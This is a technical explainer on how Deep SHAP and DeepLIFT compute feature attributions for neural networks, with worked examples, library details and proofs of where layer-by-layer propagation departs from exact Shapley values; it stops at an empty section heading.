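# Why DeepLIFT-based SHAP attributions can misrepresent how a deep network reaches its predictions

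## What an importance score is supposed to say about a network

Deep SHAP scores how much each input to a neural network contributed to a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as part of SHAP, a framework that treats a prediction as a sum of credits and assigns them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Deep SHAP estimates these values with DeepLIFT, an older technique that passes differences backward through a network, layer by layer. The result is a feature attribution, a list with one number per input feature. Researchers in fields such as medicine and personnel analysis read these lists as accounts of how a network reached its answer.

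*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* contains a typical list of importance scores. The study trained a small network on 1,676 synthetic staff records to predict which employees would leave. For record 334, the network put the probability of leaving at almost 1. The study computed its scores on the log-odds scale, where the output for this record was 10.65 and the average over the benchmark was −6.58. Deep SHAP divided the difference of 17.23 among the features, giving +3.57 to working overtime and +2.45 to low job involvement. A long commute, being single, being young and having zero tenure in the current role also received positive scores, while high job satisfaction received −0.54.

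A step of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds of leaving by about 2.7, so +3.57 corresponds to a factor of about 35. The arithmetic that produced +3.57 does not by itself show that the network relied on overtime more than on anything else, that the same record without overtime would have come out 3.57 lower, or that a manager could make the employee less likely to leave by cutting their overtime. Each of these conclusions claims more than the one before it. The study tends toward such conclusions when it writes that the method "turns the black-box deep network into a transparent analytical artifact" and derives retention measures from the scores, though it also warns that none of its numbers describes real staff.

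### The network, and in what sense it is a black box

The attrition network takes in 40 numbers and passes them through layers of 128, 64 and 32 units to two outputs, one for staying and one for leaving. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results to a constant. Units in the inner layers then apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without this nonlinearity, each output would be a weighted sum of the 40 inputs plus a constant, and we could read each feature's contribution directly from the weights.

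Training begins from random weights. A program measures the network's error on some examples and computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process many times. Two runs that start from different random weights generally end with different weights, even when their predictions nearly agree.

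The finished network has about 15,000 adjustable numbers. A person can inspect all of them and still have no idea why the network's output for record 334 was 10.65, which is why people call it a black box. Deep SHAP, however, uses the network's internals. The SHAP software library's documentation lists two main inputs for its Deep SHAP code, the model itself and a background set, which is a sample of inputs used for comparison. The code needs the model's layers and weights because it applies DeepLIFT's rules to one unit at a time.

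Other estimators only query the model. Kernel SHAP, from the same 2017 paper, runs the model on many altered inputs and fits the scores to the outputs. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), query-only methods work on any model but have random sampling error, while methods built for one type of model are much faster. Query-only methods also give the same scores, apart from sampling noise, to functionally equivalent networks, which produce the same output for every input although their internal construction differs. Deep SHAP uses that internal construction to compute its scores, so it is not guaranteed to score such networks the same.

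### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. To pay one employee fairly, let the staff arrive in every possible order, note how much profit rises or falls when that employee walks in, and take the average. With n players, and v(S) for the profit that a group S earns, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

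where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of arrival orders in which exactly that group is already present.

For a network, the players are the input features, and we have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest choice is to give absent features their values from a reference input, such as a black image or an average patient. Then v(S) is the network's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their reference values.

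A single ReLU unit can compute the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂). In this example, the actual input is (3, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0).

| Features at their actual value | Input to the function | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (3, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (3, 1) | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the output by 2, and x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ comes first, it changes nothing because the unit is already at zero, and x₁ then raises the output by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a Shapley value of 1.5 and x₂ a value of −0.5. These sum to 1, the difference between the actual output and the reference output.

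Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a theorem that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties. Local accuracy means that the scores account for the whole output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input scores zero. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. But the theorem assumes a fixed v. If the reference input in the example changes to (2, 0), the same calculation gives 1 and −1 for the same function at the same point, and both the old and new scores are correct Shapley values.

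The choice of background determines which question an importance score answers, and it can change which features appear important. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, used two background sets to explain one network's estimate of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. Compared with the general population, age and sex accounted for much of the score. Compared with older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less and physical activity became far more important.

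Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for most networks. The 40 features in the attrition study have 2⁴⁰ subsets, more than a trillion, and all of them must be evaluated for each reference input in the background set. Deep SHAP instead uses one backward pass per reference input, so a score like +3.57 is an estimate of a Shapley value and may not be close to the exact value.

### What "reasoning" could mean

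Whether a perfect estimate would show how the network reasons depends on how that reasoning is defined. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that researchers who test explanations against a model's "true reasoning process" seldom define that process. At least three definitions are in use, and some require a score to show much more than others do.

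The most modest interpretation of an importance score is that it shows which inputs affect the output. Exact Shapley values are reasonably reliable for this, since a feature that never changes the output always receives zero. But a feature that receives zero may still affect the output, because its positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.

Under a more demanding definition, an importance score measures how the output would change if someone set an input to another value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this kind of definition when it describes attribution methods as intended to measure causal importance. In the worked example, x₁ has a score of 1.5, but resetting it to zero lowers the output by only 1.

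Lundberg and Lee's paper gives a starker example, a made-up sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, yet removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. The calculation is correct, because adding fever first raises the score by 5 and adding it after cough lowers the score by 3, which averages to 1. The Shapley value summarises the effects of several interventions, and a reader cannot recover any one of those effects from it.

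Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They apply the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers, but liken it to SHAP, whose scores form a small additive model of the larger one. In the worked example, this additive model predicts 1.5 at (3, 0), where the function gives 2, and −0.5 at (0, 1), which a ReLU unit can never output. The scores give the right direction for x₁'s effect but are a poor guide to x₂'s.

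Changing a network's input is also different from changing the world. Editing the overtime field of record 334 and rerunning the network shows how the network responds, but not whether shorter hours would keep an employee from leaving. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies the confusion of attribution with causal effect as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

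Under the most ambitious definition, an importance score describes the network's mechanism, the internal steps that turn the input into the output. Feature attributions are not meant to describe these steps. They score input features, such as overtime and commuting distance, but not units or layers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats component attribution, which scores parts such as single neurons, as a separate problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds input attribution useful for triage and debugging but insufficient alone for explaining internal computation.

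Two networks can compute the function in the worked example, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂), through different internal steps. One uses a single unit, while the other adds the outputs of two units that each produce half the amount. Their outputs agree everywhere, so their exact Shapley values agree too. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is sound for dependence and response to intervention, because both are facts about outputs, but it is false for mechanism.

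Functionally equivalent networks behave identically, so a method that scores two of them differently has failed to explain their behaviour. The scores might reflect a difference in mechanism, but that claim needs separate support, because a changed score for "overtime" does not identify which internal step changed. Tests that use only outputs can miss whether attributions reflect the mechanism. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that attributions tuned to do well on such a test could succeed through internal features other than those behind the original prediction.

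### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution represents what the model does. Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, is how convincing the attribution is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it can lead the judge to trust it without good reason.

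Scores that fit medical knowledge are easily mistaken for scores that faithfully describe a network. *ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) used DeepLIFT to explain a network that predicts death in intensive care. For one 20-year-old patient, who did die, the network gave a risk of 0.5764; abnormal coma-scale readings raised the figure and the patient's age lowered it. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez judged that the network was using sensible features. Doctors would probably agree, but their agreement would confirm only that the scores fit medical knowledge. The paper also recounts the case of a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A faithful attribution for that model would have been valuable because it would have looked wrong to any physician.

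Part of the original evidence for SHAP has this weakness. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide credit for the sickness score and 52 to divide the winnings in a small contest, and found that SHAP matched their answers better than rival methods did. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that blur plausibility and faithfulness, which seems slightly harsh to me.

Participants knew the rules of both games, so their agreement shows that the Shapley value divides credit much as people do when they understand the function. It doesn't show whether the scores are accurate for a deep network, which nobody understands in that way.

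*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested the link in a controlled setting where a model could rely on a shortcut. Training methods that made explanations more plausible did not necessarily reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, and better behaviour did not necessarily come with more plausible explanations. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure, because different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

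Stability is how little an attribution changes under a change that should not matter, such as faint noise in the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure its absence as the largest change in the scores when the input moves by no more than a chosen distance r. With Φ(f, x) for the list of scores that a method gives to model f at input x, the measure is

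max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A method can achieve the best possible result, zero, by returning the same list for every input. For example, a program could print +3.57 for overtime and +2.45 for job involvement whatever record it receives. Its output would stay the same if someone added noise, changed the background set or retrained the network, and personnel managers may well find it convincing. But the attrition study also explained record 983, a 55-year-old with high job involvement and no overtime, for whom Deep SHAP gave overtime −0.94 and job involvement −1.67. The program would print the same two positive scores for this record, and would do so even if the network had no overtime input.

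Yeh and colleagues do not dismiss stability for this reason. When they smoothed attributions moderately by averaging over nearby inputs, the scores in most cases became more stable and more closely matched how the output changed under larger alterations of the input. Smoothing without limit, however, produces the constant list again. Some changes should also affect the scores. If retraining alters which inputs a network depends on, an attribution that stays the same is wrong.

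## How DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP compute the scores

One way to score a network's inputs is by gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all the inputs, so scoring a million pixels takes only a little longer than making a prediction. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT to handle two situations in which gradients give misleading scores.

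One problem is saturation, which occurs when the inputs have already had their full effect. In a small network that computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), the output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If both inputs equal 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero, and resetting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Gradients and methods that remove one input at a time therefore both give i₁ and i₂ no importance, even though the output would be 0 if both were 0.

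Gradient-based scores can also jump at a threshold. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, x − 10) has a gradient of 0 just below x = 10 and a gradient of 1 just above it. Gradient × input, a popular refinement, multiplies each gradient by the input's value. When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the unit's output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the score for x jumps from 0 to 10.01, and the unit's constant gets a score of −10. In a simulated DNA task, Shrikumar and colleagues found that such jumps could give weak matches to a pattern too much importance.

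### Differences instead of rates

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the actual input and once on a reference input. If a unit has the value t in the first run and t⁰ in the second, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides the output's difference among the inputs x₁, …, xₙ that determine it. If C(xᵢ→t) is the contribution of xᵢ, the contributions must satisfy

C(x₁→t) + … + C(xₙ→t) = Δt

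Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement summation-to-delta. To pass contributions back through several layers, they use multipliers. A multiplier is the ratio of a contribution to the difference that produces it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

It resembles a derivative, but covers the whole step from the reference value to the actual value. Derivatives combine across layers by the chain rule, and DeepLIFT combines multipliers in the same way. For an input xᵢ that affects the output z through hidden units yⱼ,

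m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

Multiplying the result by Δxᵢ gives the contribution of xᵢ to Δz. These contributions add up to Δz, because summing Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→yⱼ) over the inputs gives Δyⱼ, and summing Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ→z) over the hidden units gives Δz.

The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, whereas the chain rule for derivatives is a theorem about the function that the layers compute together. Shrikumar and colleagues justify the definition by showing that it preserves summation-to-delta. This is a weak justification, because many other ways of dividing Δz among the inputs have the same total, so a correct total doesn't show that each input received the right share.

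### The Linear and Rescale rules

Applying the chain rule requires a multiplier for every step from one unit to the next. For a weighted sum y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the constant b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and receives no credit, leaving Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. The Linear rule gives xᵢ the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ, so the multiplier for xᵢ is the weight wᵢ.

A nonlinear function such as ReLU has only one input, so summation-to-delta sends the whole of Δy to that input. The Rescale rule therefore sets

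m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero, this ratio becomes numerically unstable, so the rule uses the ordinary gradient instead. For a ReLU, the multiplier is 1 if the unit is on in both runs and 0 if it is off in both. If the unit is on in only one run, the multiplier is between 0 and 1.

The Rescale rule handles both cases where gradients fail. In the saturated network, with (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the maximum falls from 1 to −1 while the unit's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each input receives a score of 0.5. For the threshold unit at x = 10.01, with a reference of 0, the score is 0.01, which equals the change in the unit's output.

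The earlier Shapley value example also illustrates the whole calculation. With a ReLU on each input, its function becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), which gives the same output as the original when neither input is negative. The actual input is again (3, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

| Quantity | Reference run | Actual run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
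| Input to the last unit, ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The backward pass starts at the last unit, whose multiplier is 1/2 = 0.5. The weighted sum before it has weights of 1 and −1. The two inner ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so their multipliers are 3/3 = 1 and 1/1 = 1. The product is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 along the path from x₁ and 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5 along the path from x₂. Multiplying these products by the inputs' differences from the reference, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

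These are the exact Shapley values, although DeepLIFT never evaluated the function at (3, 0) or (0, 1). Gradient × input would give 3 and −1, which add up to 2, but the output is 1.

### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to a unit by the same factor. This can produce misleading scores when some contributions push the unit up and others push it down. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂).

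For the input (5, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the output is 3. The difference i₁ − i₂ is 2, which passes through the ReLU unchanged, so the multiplier is 1. Input i₁ contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and i₂ receives the full score of 3. Yet changing only i₂ from 0 to 3 would have left the output at 0, since the smaller of 0 and 3 is 0.

The RevealCancel rule treats the two directions separately. It pools the positive contributions to the unit's input into Δx⁺ and the negative ones into Δx⁻, then measures the effect of each pool with and without the other:

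Δy⁺ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) ]

Δy⁻ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) ]

The unit now has two multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the example, Δx⁺ is 5 and Δx⁻ is −3, which gives Δy⁺ = 3.5 and Δy⁻ = −1.5. The score for i₁ is now 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the score for i₂ is also 1.5, so both match the Shapley values.

The Linear rule also has to keep positive and negative parts separate. When a hidden unit's positive and negative parts cancel, its difference from the reference is zero. The rule then assigns half the unit's weight to the next unit's positive part and half to its negative part, so that importance can still pass through.

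The Rescale and RevealCancel rules for nonlinear units both calculate Shapley values for groups of inputs. In their 2022 paper on series of models, Chen and colleagues describe a family of rules that divide a unit's inputs into K groups, calculate each group's exact Shapley value and split it among the group's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would bring the result for that unit closer to the inputs' Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

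In the worked example, the last unit has one positive and one negative input, so grouping inputs by sign is enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. At (4, 1), RevealCancel gives these values, 2.5 and −0.5, while Rescale gives about 2.67 and −0.67.

Shrikumar and colleagues nonetheless prefer the Rescale rule for some layers. Suppose a ReLU's input is −5 in the reference run, and contributions of +7 and −6 bring it to −4. The unit is off in both runs, so Rescale gives both contributions a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because the positive contribution would have switched the unit on if it had been added first. If the unit detects a pattern that is absent from the input, these scores may be noise. For their DNA network, Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale in the convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for short patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected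 layer that combines the results.

The scores of 1 and −1 are the correct Shapley values for this unit, so someone who removes them as noise departs from the Shapley values to get a cleaner description of the network.

### Which output and which reference

Before applying any rule, the user has to choose which number to explain. A network that predicts a probability often ends with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0), the probability is almost 1 and x₁ receives a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, and each feature receives 0.25.

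The score of x₁ has halved although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the sigmoid's input, and the contribution of x₁ then rises from 50 to 100. The attrition study's log-odds scores use the same kind of scale.

Networks that choose between several classes usually end with a softmax, which turns one number per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every class's number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that contributes +2 to all of them has no effect on the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues remove such contributions by subtracting a feature's average score over all classes from its score for each class.

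The user also chooses the reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* recommends choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against. Its reference for handwritten digits was an all-black image. For DNA, it used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores across the copies. The documentation for the paper's code, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, still describes finding the best reference as an open problem.

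Each score is a multiplier times Δxᵢ, so a feature with the same value in both runs always scores zero. For example, a black pixel scores zero against a black reference, even if the network depends on it being black.

### What Deep SHAP estimates

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by how the model's expected output changes as one learns the values of its features. If z is a random input and S is a set of features, the payoff in the Shapley calculation is

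v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ]

SHAP defines the value of a set of features S as the model's average output over inputs that share the values of the actual input x for the features in S. This value is the model's overall average output when S is empty and f(x) when S contains every feature.

Lundberg and Lee write the explanation as a small, separate model, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. DeepLIFT satisfies two of the three properties in their theorem, local accuracy and missingness. It satisfies the third, consistency, only if it always produces the Shapley values.

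Calculating v(S) exactly would require knowing how all the features vary together. Lundberg and Lee simplify the problem in two steps. If R is the set of features outside S, the steps are

E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, z_R) ], which assumes independent features

E[ f(x_S, z_R) ] ≈ f(x_S, E[z_R]), which assumes a linear model

Suppose S contains only an employee's age, which is 21. The exact definition averages the network's output over employees who are 21. The first simplification assumes that features are independent, although age and length of service rarely are. It fills in the other features from employees of any age, so it may pair an age of 21 with twenty years of service. The second runs the network once, with the average value of every other feature, even if this means entering 0.3 in an overtime field that should contain 0 or 1. This would give the same result as averaging the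 outputs if the network were linear, but a ReLU network is not.

DeepLIFT matches the last step of this chain if its reference is the mean input, E[x]. Lundberg and Lee built the original Deep SHAP on this connection. Their method finds the Shapley values for each small component of the network, divides them by the inputs' differences from their means to get multipliers, and passes these back through the network with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. A ReLU has only one input, so that input gets the whole change in output. Deep SHAP therefore reduces to DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules on a network made only of these components, and it approximates the network's Shapley values only as well as those rules do.

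The 2017 paper changed how credit passes through a maximum, an operation that many image networks use to keep only the strongest signal in a small area. In its example, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together win $5 for the highest score. A gradient gives all the credit to the first man. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have won at least $4 without the other. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that computes these values for M inputs in about M² steps, whereas the direct calculation takes about M·2ᴹ.

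### Averaging over a background set

A mean input can poorly represent the inputs it averages, so *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) replaces it with a background set. This version of Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT against each reference in the set separately, then averages the scores.

The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the background set contains (0, 0) and (4, 0), whose mean is (2, 0). For the actual input (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives these scores:

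| Reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Mean input, (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The function's output is 0 at the first reference and 3 at the second, averaging 1.5. The output being explained is 1, so the scores should add up to −0.5, and the averaged scores do. The output at the mean input is also 1, so scores computed against that reference add up to zero. They also give x₁ and x₂ equal and opposite effects, while the averaged scores give x₂ three times the weight of x₁.

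Chen and colleagues prove that averaging is correct for exact Shapley values. For a background set D, they define the payoff as the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest come from a reference b:

v_D(S) = (1/|D|) Σ_b f(x_S, b_R)

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between payoffs. Since v_D is an average over references, the averaging can move outside that sum, which gives

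φᵢ(v_D) = (1/|D|) Σ_b φᵢ(v_b)

where v_b is the payoff with b as the only reference. The Shapley value for the whole background set is therefore the average of the Shapley values for its members. For a linear model the mean input gives the same answer, because averaging wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) over the references gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its mean.

The theorem only partly justifies Deep SHAP. It does not need the second simplification but still relies on the first, because v_D combines actual and reference values regardless of whether they occur together. It also applies to averages of exact Shapley values, whereas Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT's estimates. In the table, the estimates for both references happen to be exact, so their average is too. But if the Rescale rule overstates a feature's score against most references, the average will overstate it as well.

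SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background samples. According to the documentation, the error in the expected output is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so going from 100 to 1,000 would reduce it by a factor of about three. A larger background set reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct the rule that computes the scores for each reference.

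Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper extends the backward pass to chains of separate models. For example, a bank's lending model might use a credit score that another company's network produces. The bank calculates how much the credit score contributed to its decision and sends that amount to the company, which divides it among the original inputs. Neither has to reveal its model, although they must agree on the background set. Each stage preserves the total, but the method treats the credit score's contribution as a fixed amount, just as the Rescale rule treats a single unit's contribution.

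### What the libraries run

The shap library and Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, both use the Rescale rule. Kundaje Lab describes shap's DeepExplainer as identical to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for weighted sums, convolutions and one-input nonlinear functions, and notes that DeepExplainer does not support RevealCancel. According to Captum's *DeepLift* documentation page, Captum supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel planned for a later release.

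Captum uses the Rescale rule rather than RevealCancel partly for practical reasons. Software for training networks already has a backward pass that multiplies gradients layer by layer. Captum runs the actual and reference inputs together and replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with Δy/Δx, keeping the ordinary gradient if Δx is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. This takes little new code and works for many kinds of network. RevealCancel needs two multipliers per unit, but the backward pass carries only one.

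Neither library uses the 2017 paper's Shapley rule for maxima to handle max pooling. Kundaje Lab explains that this rule does not scale well, and that DeepExplainer instead credits the input that was largest in either the actual or the reference run. Captum's code does the same. In the contest example, with a reference of zero for everyone, the first man would again receive the full $5.

Both libraries do use a Shapley calculation when a network multiplies two varying quantities, as networks with gates or attention do. If a changes from a⁰ to a¹ and b from b⁰ to b¹, the contribution of a to their product is

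(a¹ − a⁰)(b⁰ + b¹) / 2

This averages the effect of changing a before b is changed and after b is changed. Captum has a similar rule for its built-in minimum operation. For inputs i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, with references of 0, that rule assigns 1.5 to each input. If the minimum is instead written as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂), the Rescale rule assigns 0 to i₁ and 3 to i₂. The two programs compute the same function, so whether i₁ appears to matter can depend solely on how the function is coded.

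Captum and the shap library can also check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Captum can report the gap as a "convergence delta", which is described in its code as a possible proxy for correctness, and shap runs an additivity check by default. These checks can catch an operation that the software handles wrongly, but they test only the total, so scores of 0 and 3 for the minimum would pass, and so would 1.5 and 1.5.

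Default settings can also change the scores. Captum's plain DeepLIFT uses an all-zero reference if the user does not supply one. Its version of Deep SHAP, *DeepLiftShap*, which Captum describes as averaging DeepLIFT scores over several references, requires the user to supply at least two.

### Related methods

Integrated gradients addresses saturation and thresholds by averaging gradients along a straight path from the reference r to the actual input x:

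IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

In the worked example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and the last ReLU is active along the second half. The average gradients are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. For a single nonlinear unit that acts on a weighted sum, integrated gradients always agrees with the Rescale rule, because the average gradient along the path is Δy/Δx. In deeper networks the two methods can differ. Kundaje Lab quotes independent researchers who found a very high correlation between the two methods and judged DeepLIFT a good approximation of integrated gradients that runs faster.

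A method can agree with integrated gradients and still disagree with SHAP, because integrated gradients changes all the features gradually and together, whereas the Shapley value switches them one at a time. For the minimum of 5 and 3, integrated gradients gives 0 and 3, as the Rescale rule does. The shap library also includes expected gradients, which its documentation describes as an adaptation of integrated gradients that samples references from a background set.

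Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older method that passes the output back through the layers as "relevance". Shrikumar and colleagues report that its original rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. Lundberg and Lee describe it as DeepLIFT with every unit's reference value set to zero. In the worked example, using zero references would change the last unit's reference input from −1 to 0 and its multiplier from 0.5 to 1. The scores would then be 3 and −1, the same as for gradient × input.

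Kernel SHAP fits the additive model g by regression, giving the output for a subset with s of the M features the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose s) · s · (M − s) ]

Lundberg and Lee prove that if the fit uses all subsets and these weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For 40 features, each single-feature subset has a weight of 1/40. The roughly 138 billion subsets with 20 features together have only a tenth of the combined weight of the 40 single-feature subsets. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone or when almost all the others are present.

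| Method | What it computes | Cost for one prediction | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Gradient at the actual input, times the input | One forward and one backward pass | Only to find gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Shares of the output, passed back through the layers | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, layer by layer |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path, times the difference from reference | One forward and one backward pass per step on the path | Only to find gradients |
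| Kernel SHAP | Regression on the outputs for altered inputs | Often thousands of forward passes | No |
| Deep SHAP | Average of DeepLIFT scores over a background set | One DeepLIFT calculation per reference | Yes, layer by layer |

The last column matters for functionally equivalent networks. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so these networks have the same gradients, except possibly at points where a ReLU switches on or off. Gradient × input and integrated gradients therefore give them the same scores, even though the software uses the weights to compute the gradients. DeepLIFT's multipliers also depend on the intermediate values, which can differ between the networks.

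Deep SHAP's main advantage is speed. Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix* lists one pass per example for DeepLIFT and one per step for integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain each handwritten digit with Kernel SHAP, while Deep SHAP with 100 references needs 100 DeepLIFT calculations. More samples reduce Kernel SHAP's random error. However, Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey classifies Deep SHAP as a biased estimator because of its chain rule and its approximations at each layer. Neither more computing time nor a larger background set removes that bias.

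## Proofs that the layer-by-layer calculation can miss the Shapley value

Deep SHAP's scores are exact Shapley values for any network made only of weighted sums. Suppose the output is b + Σ wᵢxᵢ and the reference input is r. Switching feature i from rᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), regardless of which other features have already switched. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders of switching, so it also equals wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), the score the Linear rule gives.

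Stacking linear layers introduces no error. If one layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies by W₂, together they multiply by W₂W₁, and the chain rule for multipliers computes exactly that product. More generally, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) prove in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, gradient × input and removing one feature at a time all give the exact Shapley values on a linear model with an all-zero reference. Any disagreement between these methods therefore comes from the nonlinear units.

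Errors can arise only where a nonlinear unit combines several features. If a network processes each feature separately and adds the results at the end, summation-to-delta gives each feature its own effect, so the scores are again exact.

### Why Shapley values have no chain rule

The Rescale rule in effect replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line through the unit's values in the reference run and the actual run. This gives a linear approximation of the network that matches the real network at the reference and actual inputs. Rescale scores are the exact Shapley values of this approximation. The real network's Shapley values also depend on its outputs for mixtures of the two inputs, where the approximation may be wrong.

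In the worked example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), the last unit's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The line through these points gives 1.5 at the mixture (3, 0), where the network gives 2. At (0, 1) the line gives −0.5 and the network gives 0. Both line values are 0.5 too low. With two features, the Shapley values depend only on the total change and on the difference between the two mixtures, so the equal errors cancel by coincidence and Rescale gives the correct 1.5 and −0.5.

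Ancona and colleagues state that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues call passing a nonlinear unit's score back linearly "clearly an approximation" but say it is justified because it is fast and its attributions sum to the correct total. Researchers still use it as an efficient approximation. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), for example, uses DeepLIFT's multipliers to pass Shapley values from layer to layer.

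### One function, two sets of scores

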